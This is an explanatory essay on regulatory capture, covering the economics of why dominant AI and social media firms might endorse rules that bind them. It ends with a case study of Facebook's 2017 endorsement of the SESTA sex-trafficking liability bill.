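# Regulatory capture and the large AI and social media firms that call for their own regulation

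## What regulatory capture is, and why support for regulation raises the suspicion

Large technology companies usually oppose new regulation, but some of the largest have asked governments for it. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), called for "a more active role for governments and regulators" in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet* (2019). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that regulation of AI "is essential" and suggested that the government consider licensing or registering the most capable models.

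Requests like these attract suspicion. The news report *Facebook chief wants 'more active' govt role regulating internet* (2019) described Zuckerberg's change of position as an apparent attempt to help steer a debate already moving toward regulation. Fortune (2019) gave the more mundane explanation that Facebook had realised rules were coming anyway and wanted one set instead of many. Critics of both companies often go further and speak of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry to the public's detriment.

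The suspicion is much older than the internet. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though that supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter records only what one interested man expected the commission to become, although scholars have long quoted it as proof that the railroads controlled their regulator. Much of the evidence about technology firms likewise shows that a firm had a reason to want a regulator, but not what the firm then got.

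Definitions of capture vary in strictness. The modern idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Carpenter and Moss require that regulation move away from the public interest and toward the industry's, consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, do not require intent, only a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, also draw on a looser definition, under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated firms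 favour. Taken literally, that definition would include good policies that firms also favour.

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a rule, and capture is one possible result. Wei and colleagues do not count it as capture when a firm lobbies and loses, or when it wins a change that leaves the public better off. They also exclude bad laws that no company influenced.

Expert advice is harder to distinguish from capture, because regulators need information that only the firms have. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, discuss a model by Nolan McCarty in which regulators who sincerely pursue the public interest still make industry-friendly decisions, because the subject is complex and businesses understand it best. In some cases, such decisions may be the best result available if the alternatives are a ban or no regulation at all.

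Some rules also suit a firm without being the result of capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers attributed the decision to established stations' efforts to keep competitors off the air. Moss and a co-author reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. The stations had little need to, because listeners and manufacturers wanted the same decision, which kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

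### Adding rules and removing them

In the older literature, capture means more regulation. Established firms obtain an entry barrier, a cost or legal requirement that newcomers must meet before they can compete. The economist W. Kip Viscusi thought the US limits on cotton dust in workplaces were one. Once the large firms had paid for the equipment to comply, they stopped asking for changes, presumably because the same expense now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss consider this conclusion hasty, because the limits could also have survived through inertia, public support, or the many opportunities to block change in US politics.

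Capture can also remove, delay or dilute regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. It includes lenient enforcement as well as repeal, and they think industry pressure of this sort is now probably much more common than pressure for additional rules. One reason they give is that firms can agree on it, because lower costs help every company in an industry, whereas an entry barrier helps some and hurts others. So when a large firm asks for a rule and its smaller competitors object, the split fits the entry-barrier theory, but it would also appear if the large firm sincerely thought the rule necessary.

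A public endorsement is compatible with either kind of capture. A firm may back a licence that small rivals cannot afford. It may also back a mild bill because a strict one is close to passing. This is a form of steering, which means supporting a rule in order to shape its content or displace a stricter one. The policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not agree on why AI companies sometimes support regulation. One thought that some companies might really want to protect public health and safety. Another suspected that large firms want the law to require what they already do, so that they would have to spend little more while competitors catch up.

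Those who allege regulatory capture have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, including those from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A company that would prefer no rule at all has a motive to describe any rule as capture.

### Where a firm can shape a rule

Companies can influence regulation before a bill exists by shaping what lawmakers see as the problem. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried about this agenda-setting more than anything else. They described companies hosting workshops for policymakers on which AI harms matter most, and announcing voluntary safety commitments that then become the starting point for legislation. Such influence leaves little evidence, and it is hard to know afterwards what lawmakers would otherwise have worried about.

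Once a legislature drafts a bill, the argument moves to which companies it covers, the size or computing power above which it applies, and what it exempts. The interviewees pointed to industry efforts to widen an exemption for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Changes won at this stage tend to last because, as Carpenter and Moss observe, an agency will struggle to serve the public interest under a statute that favors industry.

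US statutes often leave the details to a federal agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on who gains from this process is mixed. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, while later ones with more data found that it did. But an analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, and that agencies often cited well-resourced groups only to reject their requests.

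Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments sent to federal agencies on AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. This counts against the theory that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material, at least in comments to agencies. It is weak evidence about influence in general, because citation counts don't show whom the agencies listened to, and companies have the advantage in lobbying, in the media and in testimony to Congress.

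Technical standards determine which tests a firm must run, what it must measure and what it must document to comply. Companies supply much of the expertise for these standards, and Birhane and colleagues list as a mechanism of capture a consortium dictating practices without involving the other people affected. They also cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped to draft. By their account, the code grew weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional.

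Enforcement comes last, and a rule that nobody enforces puts little burden on a firm. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, discussing racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook, said that technology companies had broken long-standing rules for up to ten years because the enforcers neither understood what was happening nor had the capacity to act. That is a serious failure of regulation, but it is capture only if the companies helped to keep the enforcers weak or ignorant.

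### Preemption and Section 230

Two features of US law matter in many of the technology cases and may be unfamiliar elsewhere.

In the United States, federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict, and a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject is said to preempt them. Congress can set a floor, which overrides weaker state laws but allows stricter ones, or a ceiling, which bars states from adding requirements of their own. Federal agencies can also preempt state laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised, which Carpenter and Moss cite as an example of deregulation by preemption.

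A company can have an innocent reason to want a single federal law to replace state laws. Fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one, and Zuckerberg asked in his article for a common framework in place of rules that vary by country and state. But a weak federal standard that bars states from going further takes protection away from people in every state with a stricter law, while looking like new regulation. A firm's support for "federal rules" is therefore hard to judge without knowing which state laws the bill would cancel.

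Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, shields websites from most liability for what their users post. If someone posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Facebook. A newspaper that printed the same accusation as a reader's letter would have no such shield. In Europe, by contrast, a site can lose its protection if it knows about illegal material and leaves it up. Section 230 covers a hobbyist's forum as well as the largest platforms, so American proposals to regulate social media often add exceptions or conditions to it. A large company that accepts a narrower shield gives up some protection, but it has lawyers and moderators to deal with the added liability, which the forum may not.

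### What a charge of capture has to show

To make the charge stick against a particular firm and a particular rule, a critic has to show that

1. the firm influenced the rule;
2. the rule serves the firm; and
3. the public is worse off than under the rule that would otherwise have passed.

Carpenter and Moss set a similar but slightly higher standard. They require an account of the public interest that an opponent could in principle refute, a shift in policy away from that interest, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They accept that requiring intent will miss some real cases, but they think that finding capture where there is none is the more common mistake at present.

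A benefit to the firm is the easiest of these to show and the least informative. The economist Roger Noll observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some.

Harm to the public is the hardest to show, because it requires a comparison with something that never happened. Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests treating the statute as the expression of the public interest and asking whether industry has pulled policy away from what the legislature intended. This works reasonably well for agencies, but it is not much use when the firm helped shape the statute itself, which is the more common allegation against AI and social media companies.

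Whether a firm's conduct counts as capture can also depend entirely on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a firm gets a safety bill weakened and then endorses it. If the strict version had enough votes to pass, the public lost. If the bill would have failed without the firm's support, and the weak version still does some good, the public gained, and the same conduct is not capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the loss that capture causes, still meet the minimum that makes the regulation worth having, and strong if they fall below it. Suppose the benefits are 100, the costs are 60 and the minimum is zero. If capture causes a loss of 25, the net benefit falls from 40 to 15, so capture is weak and the regulation is still better than nothing. If the loss is 50, the regulation does net harm of 10, so capture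 is strong and the public would be better off without the regulation.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and therefore prefer repairing regulation to repealing it. Dickinson (2026), by contrast, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures should seldom write rules specifically for large technology firms, because the firms are likely to shape them, and should rely instead on general law, such as contract law and liability for harm. They disagree partly about how large *C* tends to be and partly about how much general law can do on its own.

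Five kinds of evidence bear on the technology cases, and they relate to different parts of the capture charge. Comparing a firm's public statements with its lobbying can show what it wanted and whether it told legislators the same thing it told everyone else. If a change the firm requested appears in the final text, that is decent evidence of influence, though others may have requested it too, as in the radio case.

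The text of a law specifies whom it binds, above what threshold, and which state laws it overrides. Readers can work out from this who stands to gain, but not who was responsible for the wording.

Studies that compare competition before and after a rule took effect come closest to measuring how much the rule benefited large firms. They also measure some of the harm to the public, such as when small rivals leave the market, but they do not show whether the resulting gain in privacy or safety outweighed that harm. A rule can also help a large firm that opposed it throughout.

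Interviews and coded documents are the best way to learn what happens in private, but the evidence they provide is second-hand. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews but did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so their evidence on motives comes from observers. Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles for mechanisms of capture, so their counts depend on what journalists chose to report. They also say their study does not measure the extent of capture.

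Spending records are the hardest evidence to dispute, but they show only how much effort a company made. A company may spend millions and lose, and US lobbying disclosures typically list the bill but not which changes the company wanted.

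## When a dominant firm gains from a rule that also binds it

A rule that costs a firm money can still leave it better off, either because the rule costs its competitors more or because the likely alternative would have been worse. Economists worked out most of this reasoning between 1971 and 2000, with railroads, oil refiners and chemical plants in mind. Critics of technology firms rely heavily on this reasoning but don't always say which version they mean.

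### Why an industry would want regulation at all

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler treated regulation as something that industries obtain in exchange for votes and money. A government can tax, forbid and compel, which no company can do, and Stigler thought that industries would try to use these powers for their own benefit. He listed four favours they might seek: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing.

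Established firms may prefer an entry barrier to a cash subsidy because cash attracts newcomers, who then take a share of it. By Stigler's figures, US quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. The refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to split a subsidy with every new refinery. Licensing also protected established US airlines from newcomers. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a new trunk carrier start since 1938.

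Industries can win such favours in a democracy because few voters notice them. A driver who pays slightly more for petrol has little reason to study import quotas or campaign against them, but refiners gain enough from the quotas to defend them. Dickinson applies this reasoning to AI law, along with the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a regulated industry with a narrow interest will organise more effectively than a public with a diffuse one.

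Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, which is hard to reconcile with the modern charge against large firms. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. He thought this pattern was typical of regulated industries with many firms. So even if an industry captures its regulator, its largest firm might do worse than the rest.

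Stigler also claimed more than his evidence supported. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, and conceded that the results were not robust, since more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner considered the economists' version of capture theory the most promising, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. A largely admiring ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

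Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, made the most influential correction in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a regulator sets the price that wins the most political support, which rises with the industry's profits and falls as consumers pay more. Profits peak at the price a monopolist would choose, so a small cut from that price costs the industry almost nothing. But consumers notice the cut, so the regulator gains support by making it. The industry therefore gets some of what it wants, but not all. A firm that asks for a rule likewise deals with officials who also want credit from voters.

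Peltzman has since restated Stigler's thesis in less absolute terms. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he points out that rules that do good on balance can also weaken competition. For example, large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank law of 2010, which aimed to make US banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market.

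Firms that want a rule need a public reason for it, and often another group already has one. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them too, because they have no legal competition for one day a week. When Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he expected companies to welcome his efforts to strike out expensive ones, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed.

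R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the model to AI, with AI safety advocates as the Baptists. But the model doesn't explain how a large AI company gains from a rule it must follow, because bootleggers ignore the Sunday law. It also doesn't show that the rule is bad, since Sunday closing can be good policy even if bootleggers profit from it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle described his original theory as "perhaps novel but crude".

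### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler wrote mostly about what whole industries want. The usual charge against technology companies is that some firms use regulation against others in the same industry. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) provides the standard model of this, in which a market has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If something raises the small firms' costs, they produce less, the price rises, and some of their customers move to the dominant firm.

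Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals close and hopes to recover the money later. A dominant firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if every rival stays in business. They gave the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing, and noted that government regulations can work the same way.

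When the rule also raises the dominant firm's own costs, it still gains if the price rises by more than its average cost. Salop and Scheffman's condition for this is equivalent to

rise in the small firms' marginal cost ÷ rise in the leader's average cost > 1 + e ÷ [(1 − s) × f]

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. The leader's market share is *s*, *e* measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and *f* measures how strongly the small firms increase output in response to the same rise.

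Suppose the leader has half the market, *e* is 1 and *f* is 2. The right-hand side is then 2, so for the leader to gain, the rule must raise the small firms' costs by more than twice as much as its own. If the leader has 90% of the market, the rule must raise their costs by more than six times as much. A near-monopolist has little to gain from burdening its few remaining competitors, unless one of them might grow.

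A dominant firm's rivals do not always lose from a rule that binds them all. Salop and Scheffman showed that in an industry already protected from new entrants, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can raise the whole industry's profits, provided that marginal costs rise faster than average costs and buyers don't cut back much. So if smaller competitors don't object to a rule, that is only weak evidence that it is harmless to consumers.

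This model fits a tax on each unit sold better than most technology regulation. Risk assessments, audits and legal staff are largely fixed costs, which hardly grow with the size of the firm. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that traditional theory has concentrated on variable costs. Fixed costs do not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so they give small firms no direct reason to raise their prices. They help the dominant firm mainly by making rivals leave the market or stay out.

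### Burdening entrants

Suppose a rule costs every firm in a market $20 million a year, whatever its size. For a leader with $5 billion in sales, this is 0.4% of revenue. An entrant with $50 million in sales and a 30% margin earned $15 million a year before the rule and loses $5 million a year after it, so it closes. If the leader wins 80% of the entrant's sales, it gains $40 million in revenue and, at the same 30% margin, $12 million in profit.

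One such exit brings the leader $12 million, $8 million less than the $20 million it spent. Two exits bring in $24 million, a net gain of $4 million, and three bring in $36 million, a net gain of $16 million.

The result depends on how many large firms there are. If four of them split the departing customers equally, each wins 20% of the lost sales instead of 80%, and an exit is worth $3 million to each. Seven firms must then exit before any of the four profits from the rule. The entry-barrier theory is most plausible for a firm with no rival of similar size, or for a group of firms that expects a great many small competitors to disappear.

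A dominant firm can gain much more by keeping out a competitor that would have grown than by taking over that competitor's present sales. On the same assumptions, an entrant that reached $1 billion in sales would cost the leader $240 million a year in profit. Preventing even a 5% chance of that is worth $12 million a year, as much as the leader gains from one firm's exit in the example. Such gains are hard to document because the competitor may never exist.

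An exemption for small companies removes this advantage. If the rule spares firms with less than $500 million in sales, no entrant closes, and the leader pays $20 million without gaining anything. A firm that wants an entry barrier should therefore oppose such exemptions, or at least try to keep the coverage threshold low. But a rule can come to cover more firms without being amended. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's AI frontier will cover many more models before long, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Such a firm might therefore accept an exemption that it expects to stop protecting its smaller competitors.

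How much the leader gains from fixed compliance costs also depends on how high the barriers to entry already are. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain that training a leading model is very expensive, while serving each additional customer costs very little. A newcomer that can pay for the training can probably pay another $20 million for compliance. Compliance costs are a greater threat to companies behind the frontier, where Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition, but a law that covers only the most capable models would not apply to those companies.

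A rule can fall hardest on small firms without anyone having planned it. Yandle pointed out that regulators have their own reasons to prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce, leave fewer decisions to get wrong, and have what he called "a false ring of fairness". An agency might choose a uniform rule for those reasons without hearing from a large company. Economists who have measured how Europe's privacy law affected competition can identify who gained from it, but they cannot tell from the size of the gain whether anyone intended it.

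### Moving a duty to another company

A firm can also gain if the law puts a duty on a company that supplies it, distributes its product or competes with it from a neighbouring industry. Stigler's example was the railroads, which were losing freight to trucks by the early 1930s. By then every US state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry up to 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the train.

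Stigler then compared weight limits across the states. Limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks and where the railroads' average haul was longer, since trucks competed poorly over long distances. For four-wheel trucks, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average haul. States with better roads also had higher limits, though this effect was not statistically significant for six-wheel trucks. The comparison shows that the laws matched the railroads' interests, but not that the railroads wrote them, except in cases as blatant as those of Texas and Louisiana.

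In technology, such disputes are often between companies that depend on each other, as in the argument over whether app stores or individual apps should check children's ages. Suppose the checks cost $100 million a year whichever company performs them. An app company that persuades the legislature to put the duty on the app store saves $100 million, less whatever the store recovers from it in fees. It gains even if no competitor closes, and it can still accept a smaller duty, such as acting on the ages the store passes on.

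The company may also be right about who should do the work. If the store can check each user once, while a hundred apps would each have to check separately, giving the job to the store saves everyone money. The company would then support the same law whether it cared about efficiency or only about its own interests. Its behavior can help show which motive matters more when evidence suggests that checks by the apps would be more efficient, or when a bill gives both companies a duty.

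### Replacing a strict rule with a milder one

A firm may support a rule mainly because it fears a worse one. Suppose that if the firm endorses no bill, there is a 50% chance of a strict law that would cost it $200 million, and otherwise no law. Its expected cost is $100 million. If it endorses a milder bill that would cost it $40 million, the chance of the strict law falls to 10%, and otherwise the milder bill passes. Its expected cost is then 10% of $200 million plus 90% of $40 million, or $56 million, so the firm is $44 million better off on average even though no rival is hurt.

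This strategy works only if the strict law is likely enough to pass. If it had only a 28% chance, its expected cost would also be $56 million, and the endorsement would gain the firm nothing. Firms that use this strategy should therefore endorse bills when stricter ones are advancing and lose interest when the stricter ones stall.

The endorsement can help or hurt the public, though the firm's calculation is the same either way. Suppose the strict law is worth 100 to the public, in arbitrary units, and the public's expected benefit without the endorsement is 50. If the milder law is worth 60, the endorsement raises the expected benefit to 64, because some law is now certain to pass. If the milder law is worth only 30, the expected benefit falls to 37.

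Sometimes a firm can prevent a law without any bill being introduced. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that restrain themselves just enough that a political campaign against them would not be worth its cost. For example, a campaign might cost consumers $10 million and win them a law worth $30 million, a net gain of $20 million. If the companies voluntarily provide $22 million of the same benefit, a campaign could add only $8 million, so consumers don't campaign. Consumers are $2 million better off than if they had campaigned, and the companies avoid the rest of what the law would have required.

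Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies reduced their releases when membership in conservation groups grew, and the economists took that growth as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. But the growth might also reflect customers and neighbours who would complain regardless of any law, so the evidence for the motive is indirect.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, uses experiments to test the other half of the theory, that voluntary action reduces the demand for law. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which suggests that joint commitments may do more to forestall law than one company's promises.

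*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes a similar argument about the technical methods AI companies use to make their products safe. It borrows the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding existing law and influencing future law. End-to-end encryption is one of its examples of avoidance. Encryption protects users' messages and also spares a messaging company the expense of answering government demands for messages it cannot read.

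Yew and Judge's examples of influence include safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities. In 2023 OpenAI described evaluation practices as "nascent" and suggested that government help them mature. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to a proposed California safety law by citing the "nascency" of evaluation science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that companies that design the tests become the technical authorities on safety, and that their voluntary commitments to act if a test finds danger make self-governance look sufficient. They see open-source model releases partly as a way to win exemptions. They also think that alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developers intend, can make it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

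Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques protect no one. That concession is fair, but it weakens their argument against any particular company. If the science of testing is immature, a detailed law may well require the wrong tests. A company that says so may be stalling or giving legislators sound advice, and it would use much the same words either way. It would be more informative to see whether the company supports a simpler law in the meantime and drops the objection as testing improves.

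### Other reasons to endorse a rule

The people who run a company may support regulation because they believe its product is dangerous. If so, the company would be expected to take expensive precautions that no law requires and to ask for the same things in private as in public. It would also keep supporting a bill after an amendment exempts its small competitors, whereas a company that only wanted to burden entrants would lose interest. Similarly, it would keep supporting the bill after a stricter alternative has failed, even though heading off that alternative was no longer a reason to. A company that gains by moving a duty to somebody else might keep supporting the bill in both cases, so a better test of its sincerity is whether it would still do so if the duty fell on itself.

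Opposition to an exemption is harder to interpret. A company that thinks a start-up could build a dangerous model will want the law to cover start-ups, and so will a company that wants to be rid of them. It helps to ask whether the exempted firms could plausibly cause the harm the company says it fears. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more general test, which is to give more credit to actors who are principled in their other dealings. This is sensible advice about individuals, but a company can profit from a reputation for principle, so its good conduct elsewhere is a less reliable guide to its motives.

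A second explanation is that a company may want to be careful but fear that a less careful rival will take its customers. Suppose that two AI developers are each deciding whether to spend $10 million on safety tests. Tests by either developer save each of them an expected $8 million in losses from an accident that would discredit the whole industry. But if only one developer tests, it releases its model later and loses $30 million to the other.

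If both test, each avoids $16 million in losses, pays $10 million and comes out $6 million ahead. If only one tests, it ends up $32 million behind, and its rival $38 million ahead. Each developer does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so neither tests, and both forgo the $6 million. A law that requires both to test solves the problem. Vipra and Korinek share the concern that competition may push developers to release models quickly and spend less on safety. For this reason, they see a possible safety advantage in a concentrated market, though they also count regulatory capture among its dangers.

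A company in this position also stands to gain from the law, but its interest coincides with the public's. It should care most about binding its closest competitors, and should not object to exempting firms too small to take its customers. It should also want inspections and real penalties, because its rivals could ignore a law that nobody enforced. A company that supports a mild law only to escape a strict one would prefer weak enforcement.

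Companies also value knowing what the law will be. A data centre or a new model is a large commitment, and a court ruling or a new state law can suddenly change its value. In the example of the strict and mild laws, a company that cared only about expected cost would never trade a 50% chance of a $200 million burden for a certain burden of $110 million, but one that valued certainty enough might. Such a company should accept a fairly demanding rule if it is clear and stable, and object to vague rules even when they are lenient.

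Ball proposes a scheme that would appeal to such a company. Developers of frontier AI could choose to have a private body, authorised and overseen by the government, certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, they would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. This protection would be worth money to developers and make their legal position more predictable. A strict certification standard might give the public more safety than lawsuits would have, but under a lax one, people harmed by misuse would lose a claim and get little in return. Ball proposes safeguards against a race to the bottom in standards, and whether the public benefits depends heavily on whether they would work.

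Reputation is the easiest motive to act on, because a company only has to say that it welcomes regulation. Doing so may reassure customers, employees and legislators, particularly after a scandal. A company that wants only this benefit would probably keep its statements general and put little effort into the details of any bill. A company that wants a rule to keep out competitors or to replace a stricter one has to work on the details, because the rule's value to it depends on thresholds, exemptions and definitions. Heavy lobbying over those details is evidence that an endorsement was more than public relations, although a sincere company would lobby over them as well.

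### From a possible motive to a particular firm

Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) gives the most direct argument that AI safety law is vulnerable to capture. Metcalf defines capture as the use of economic or political power to turn regulation into unjust enrichment, and argues that AI safety has enormous potential for it. The paper describes harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably cause, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. Metcalf presents the argument as a call for caution, and it is more persuasive as a warning about how to write a law than as a finding about any company that has supported one.

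Vipra and Korinek's analysis suggests that forgoing safety rules will not keep the AI market competitive if high fixed costs push the market for the best models toward monopoly anyway. They recommend regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, while watching for lobbying that would keep out new firms. The strength of the tendency toward monopoly matters because the weaker it is, the more competition a captured rule could destroy.

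Metcalf fears safety laws that enrich powerful companies, while Yew and Judge fear safety work that keeps laws from passing. These worries are nearly opposite, but both outcomes can happen. A critic who switches between them can accuse a company of capture whether it supports or opposes a safety bill. The accusation is worth testing only if the critic specifies how the company would gain, and therefore which amendment or event should have changed its position.

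Even then, a model can show only that an endorsement would be profitable under certain conditions. It has no bearing on whether the firm influenced the law. Salop and Scheffman treated the dominant firm's profit, the injury to its rivals and the loss to consumers as separate questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

It is often impossible to calculate how much a real company profits from such a rule. In the entry-barrier example, whether the leader gains depends on how many entrants close and who wins their customers, which the leader can only guess when it decides whether to support the bill. In the example of the strict and mild laws, the answer depends on whether the strict law had more than a 28% chance of passing, and nobody can observe that chance once the milder law has passed. The company's own estimate would be better evidence of its motive, but outsiders rarely see it, and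 the company may never have written it down.

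## Facebook and the 2018 sex-trafficking liability law

In November 2017 Facebook endorsed a bill it had previously opposed, which would make it easier to sue websites, including Facebook, over sex trafficking. Some executives at smaller companies concluded that Facebook wanted to expose them to lawsuits that only a very large company could afford. Others thought Facebook had given in because it was in political trouble. The bill became law in April 2018 and was the first major revision of Section 230 since 1996.

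### Backpage and the gap in the law

Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, removed its adult section in September 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers of sex moved to a competitor, Backpage.com, which became the market leader, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Some of the people advertised on Backpage were trafficking victims, including children.

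Victims sued Backpage and lost. In the best-known case, three young women alleged that men who found them through the site had repeatedly raped them when they were teenagers, and Backpage defeated the suit under Section 230. In 2017 a Senate subcommittee reported that Backpage had deleted words such as "teenage" and "little girl" from advertisements before publishing them. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites the view of Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230, that this discovery would arguably have weakened Backpage's immunity in later cases even without a new law.

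Section 230 had never blocked federal criminal charges, and advertising trafficking victims had been a specific federal crime since 2015. A federal grand jury was already investigating Backpage. But Section 230 blocked most state prosecutions and victims' lawsuits, and two bills aimed to change that. Representative Ann Wagner introduced the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) in the House in April 2017. Senators Rob Portman and Richard Blumenthal followed in August with the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA).

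### The deal of November 2017

The Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Facebook, Google, Amazon and Twitter, opposed SESTA from the start. Its *Statement On The Introduction Of The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act* called the bill "overly broad" and predicted frivolous suits against legitimate companies. It also warned that companies would take on new liability by trying to prevent trafficking.

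By the Senate hearing on 19 September, the Internet Association had announced that it supported the bill's goals and was working with senators on amendments. Next TV's *Computer Cos. to Hill* reported that the group's general counsel, Abigail Slater, gave an example of an amendment it could accept, which would let victims sue companies that had demonstrated "knowledge and intent" to facilitate trafficking.

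A revised text from the Senate Commerce Committee (2017) is marked 11:23 a.m. on 3 November. The Internet Association endorsed it within hours. Its *Statement In Support Of The Bipartisan Compromise* said the changes would "protect good actors in the ecosystem". The speed of the endorsement suggests that the association knew about the changes in advance, though it doesn't show who drafted them.

Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, also endorsed the bill on 7 November, according to Insurance Journal. She wrote that it would let platforms fight trafficking while giving victims "the chance to seek justice against companies that don't". The committee approved the bill the next day without debate.

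The U.S. Senate's *Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act of 2017* (2017) contains the bill's August and November versions, which differ in four main ways.

| Subject | August 2017 | November 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| "Participation in a venture" | "knowing conduct", "by any means", that assists, supports or facilitates trafficking | "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" trafficking |
| Victims' federal lawsuits | Section 230 does not limit them | Section 230 does not limit them if the underlying conduct violates the criminal trafficking law |
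| State action | Criminal prosecutions and civil enforcement | Criminal prosecutions, plus federal civil suits by state attorneys general |
| Section 230's protection for removing offensive material in good faith | No exception to preserve it | Preserved |

The definition of "participation in a venture" mattered most. Federal law already punished anyone who knowingly benefited from taking part in a sex-trafficking venture, and the bill defined taking part. Critics feared that if a trafficker arranged meetings through a dating app, the company's knowing operation of a messaging service would count as "knowing conduct" that facilitates trafficking, even if nobody at the company had heard of the trafficker. Under the November wording, a company takes part only if it knowingly facilitates the trafficking.

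The new wording protected any website that was unaware of what a particular user was doing, whether it belonged to Facebook or a hobbyist. Neither version of the bill had a coverage threshold. But the new wording didn't settle what a company had to know. Techdirt, a technology blog that campaigned against the bill, asked in *Internet Association Sells Out The Internet* (2017) whether a site would be liable for knowing about a specific advertisement or merely for knowing that traffickers sometimes used its service. Viacom and YouTube had spent years in court over much the same question in copyright law. Brookings also cites a later legal analysis which found that the new definition may not have narrowed the law as Congress intended.

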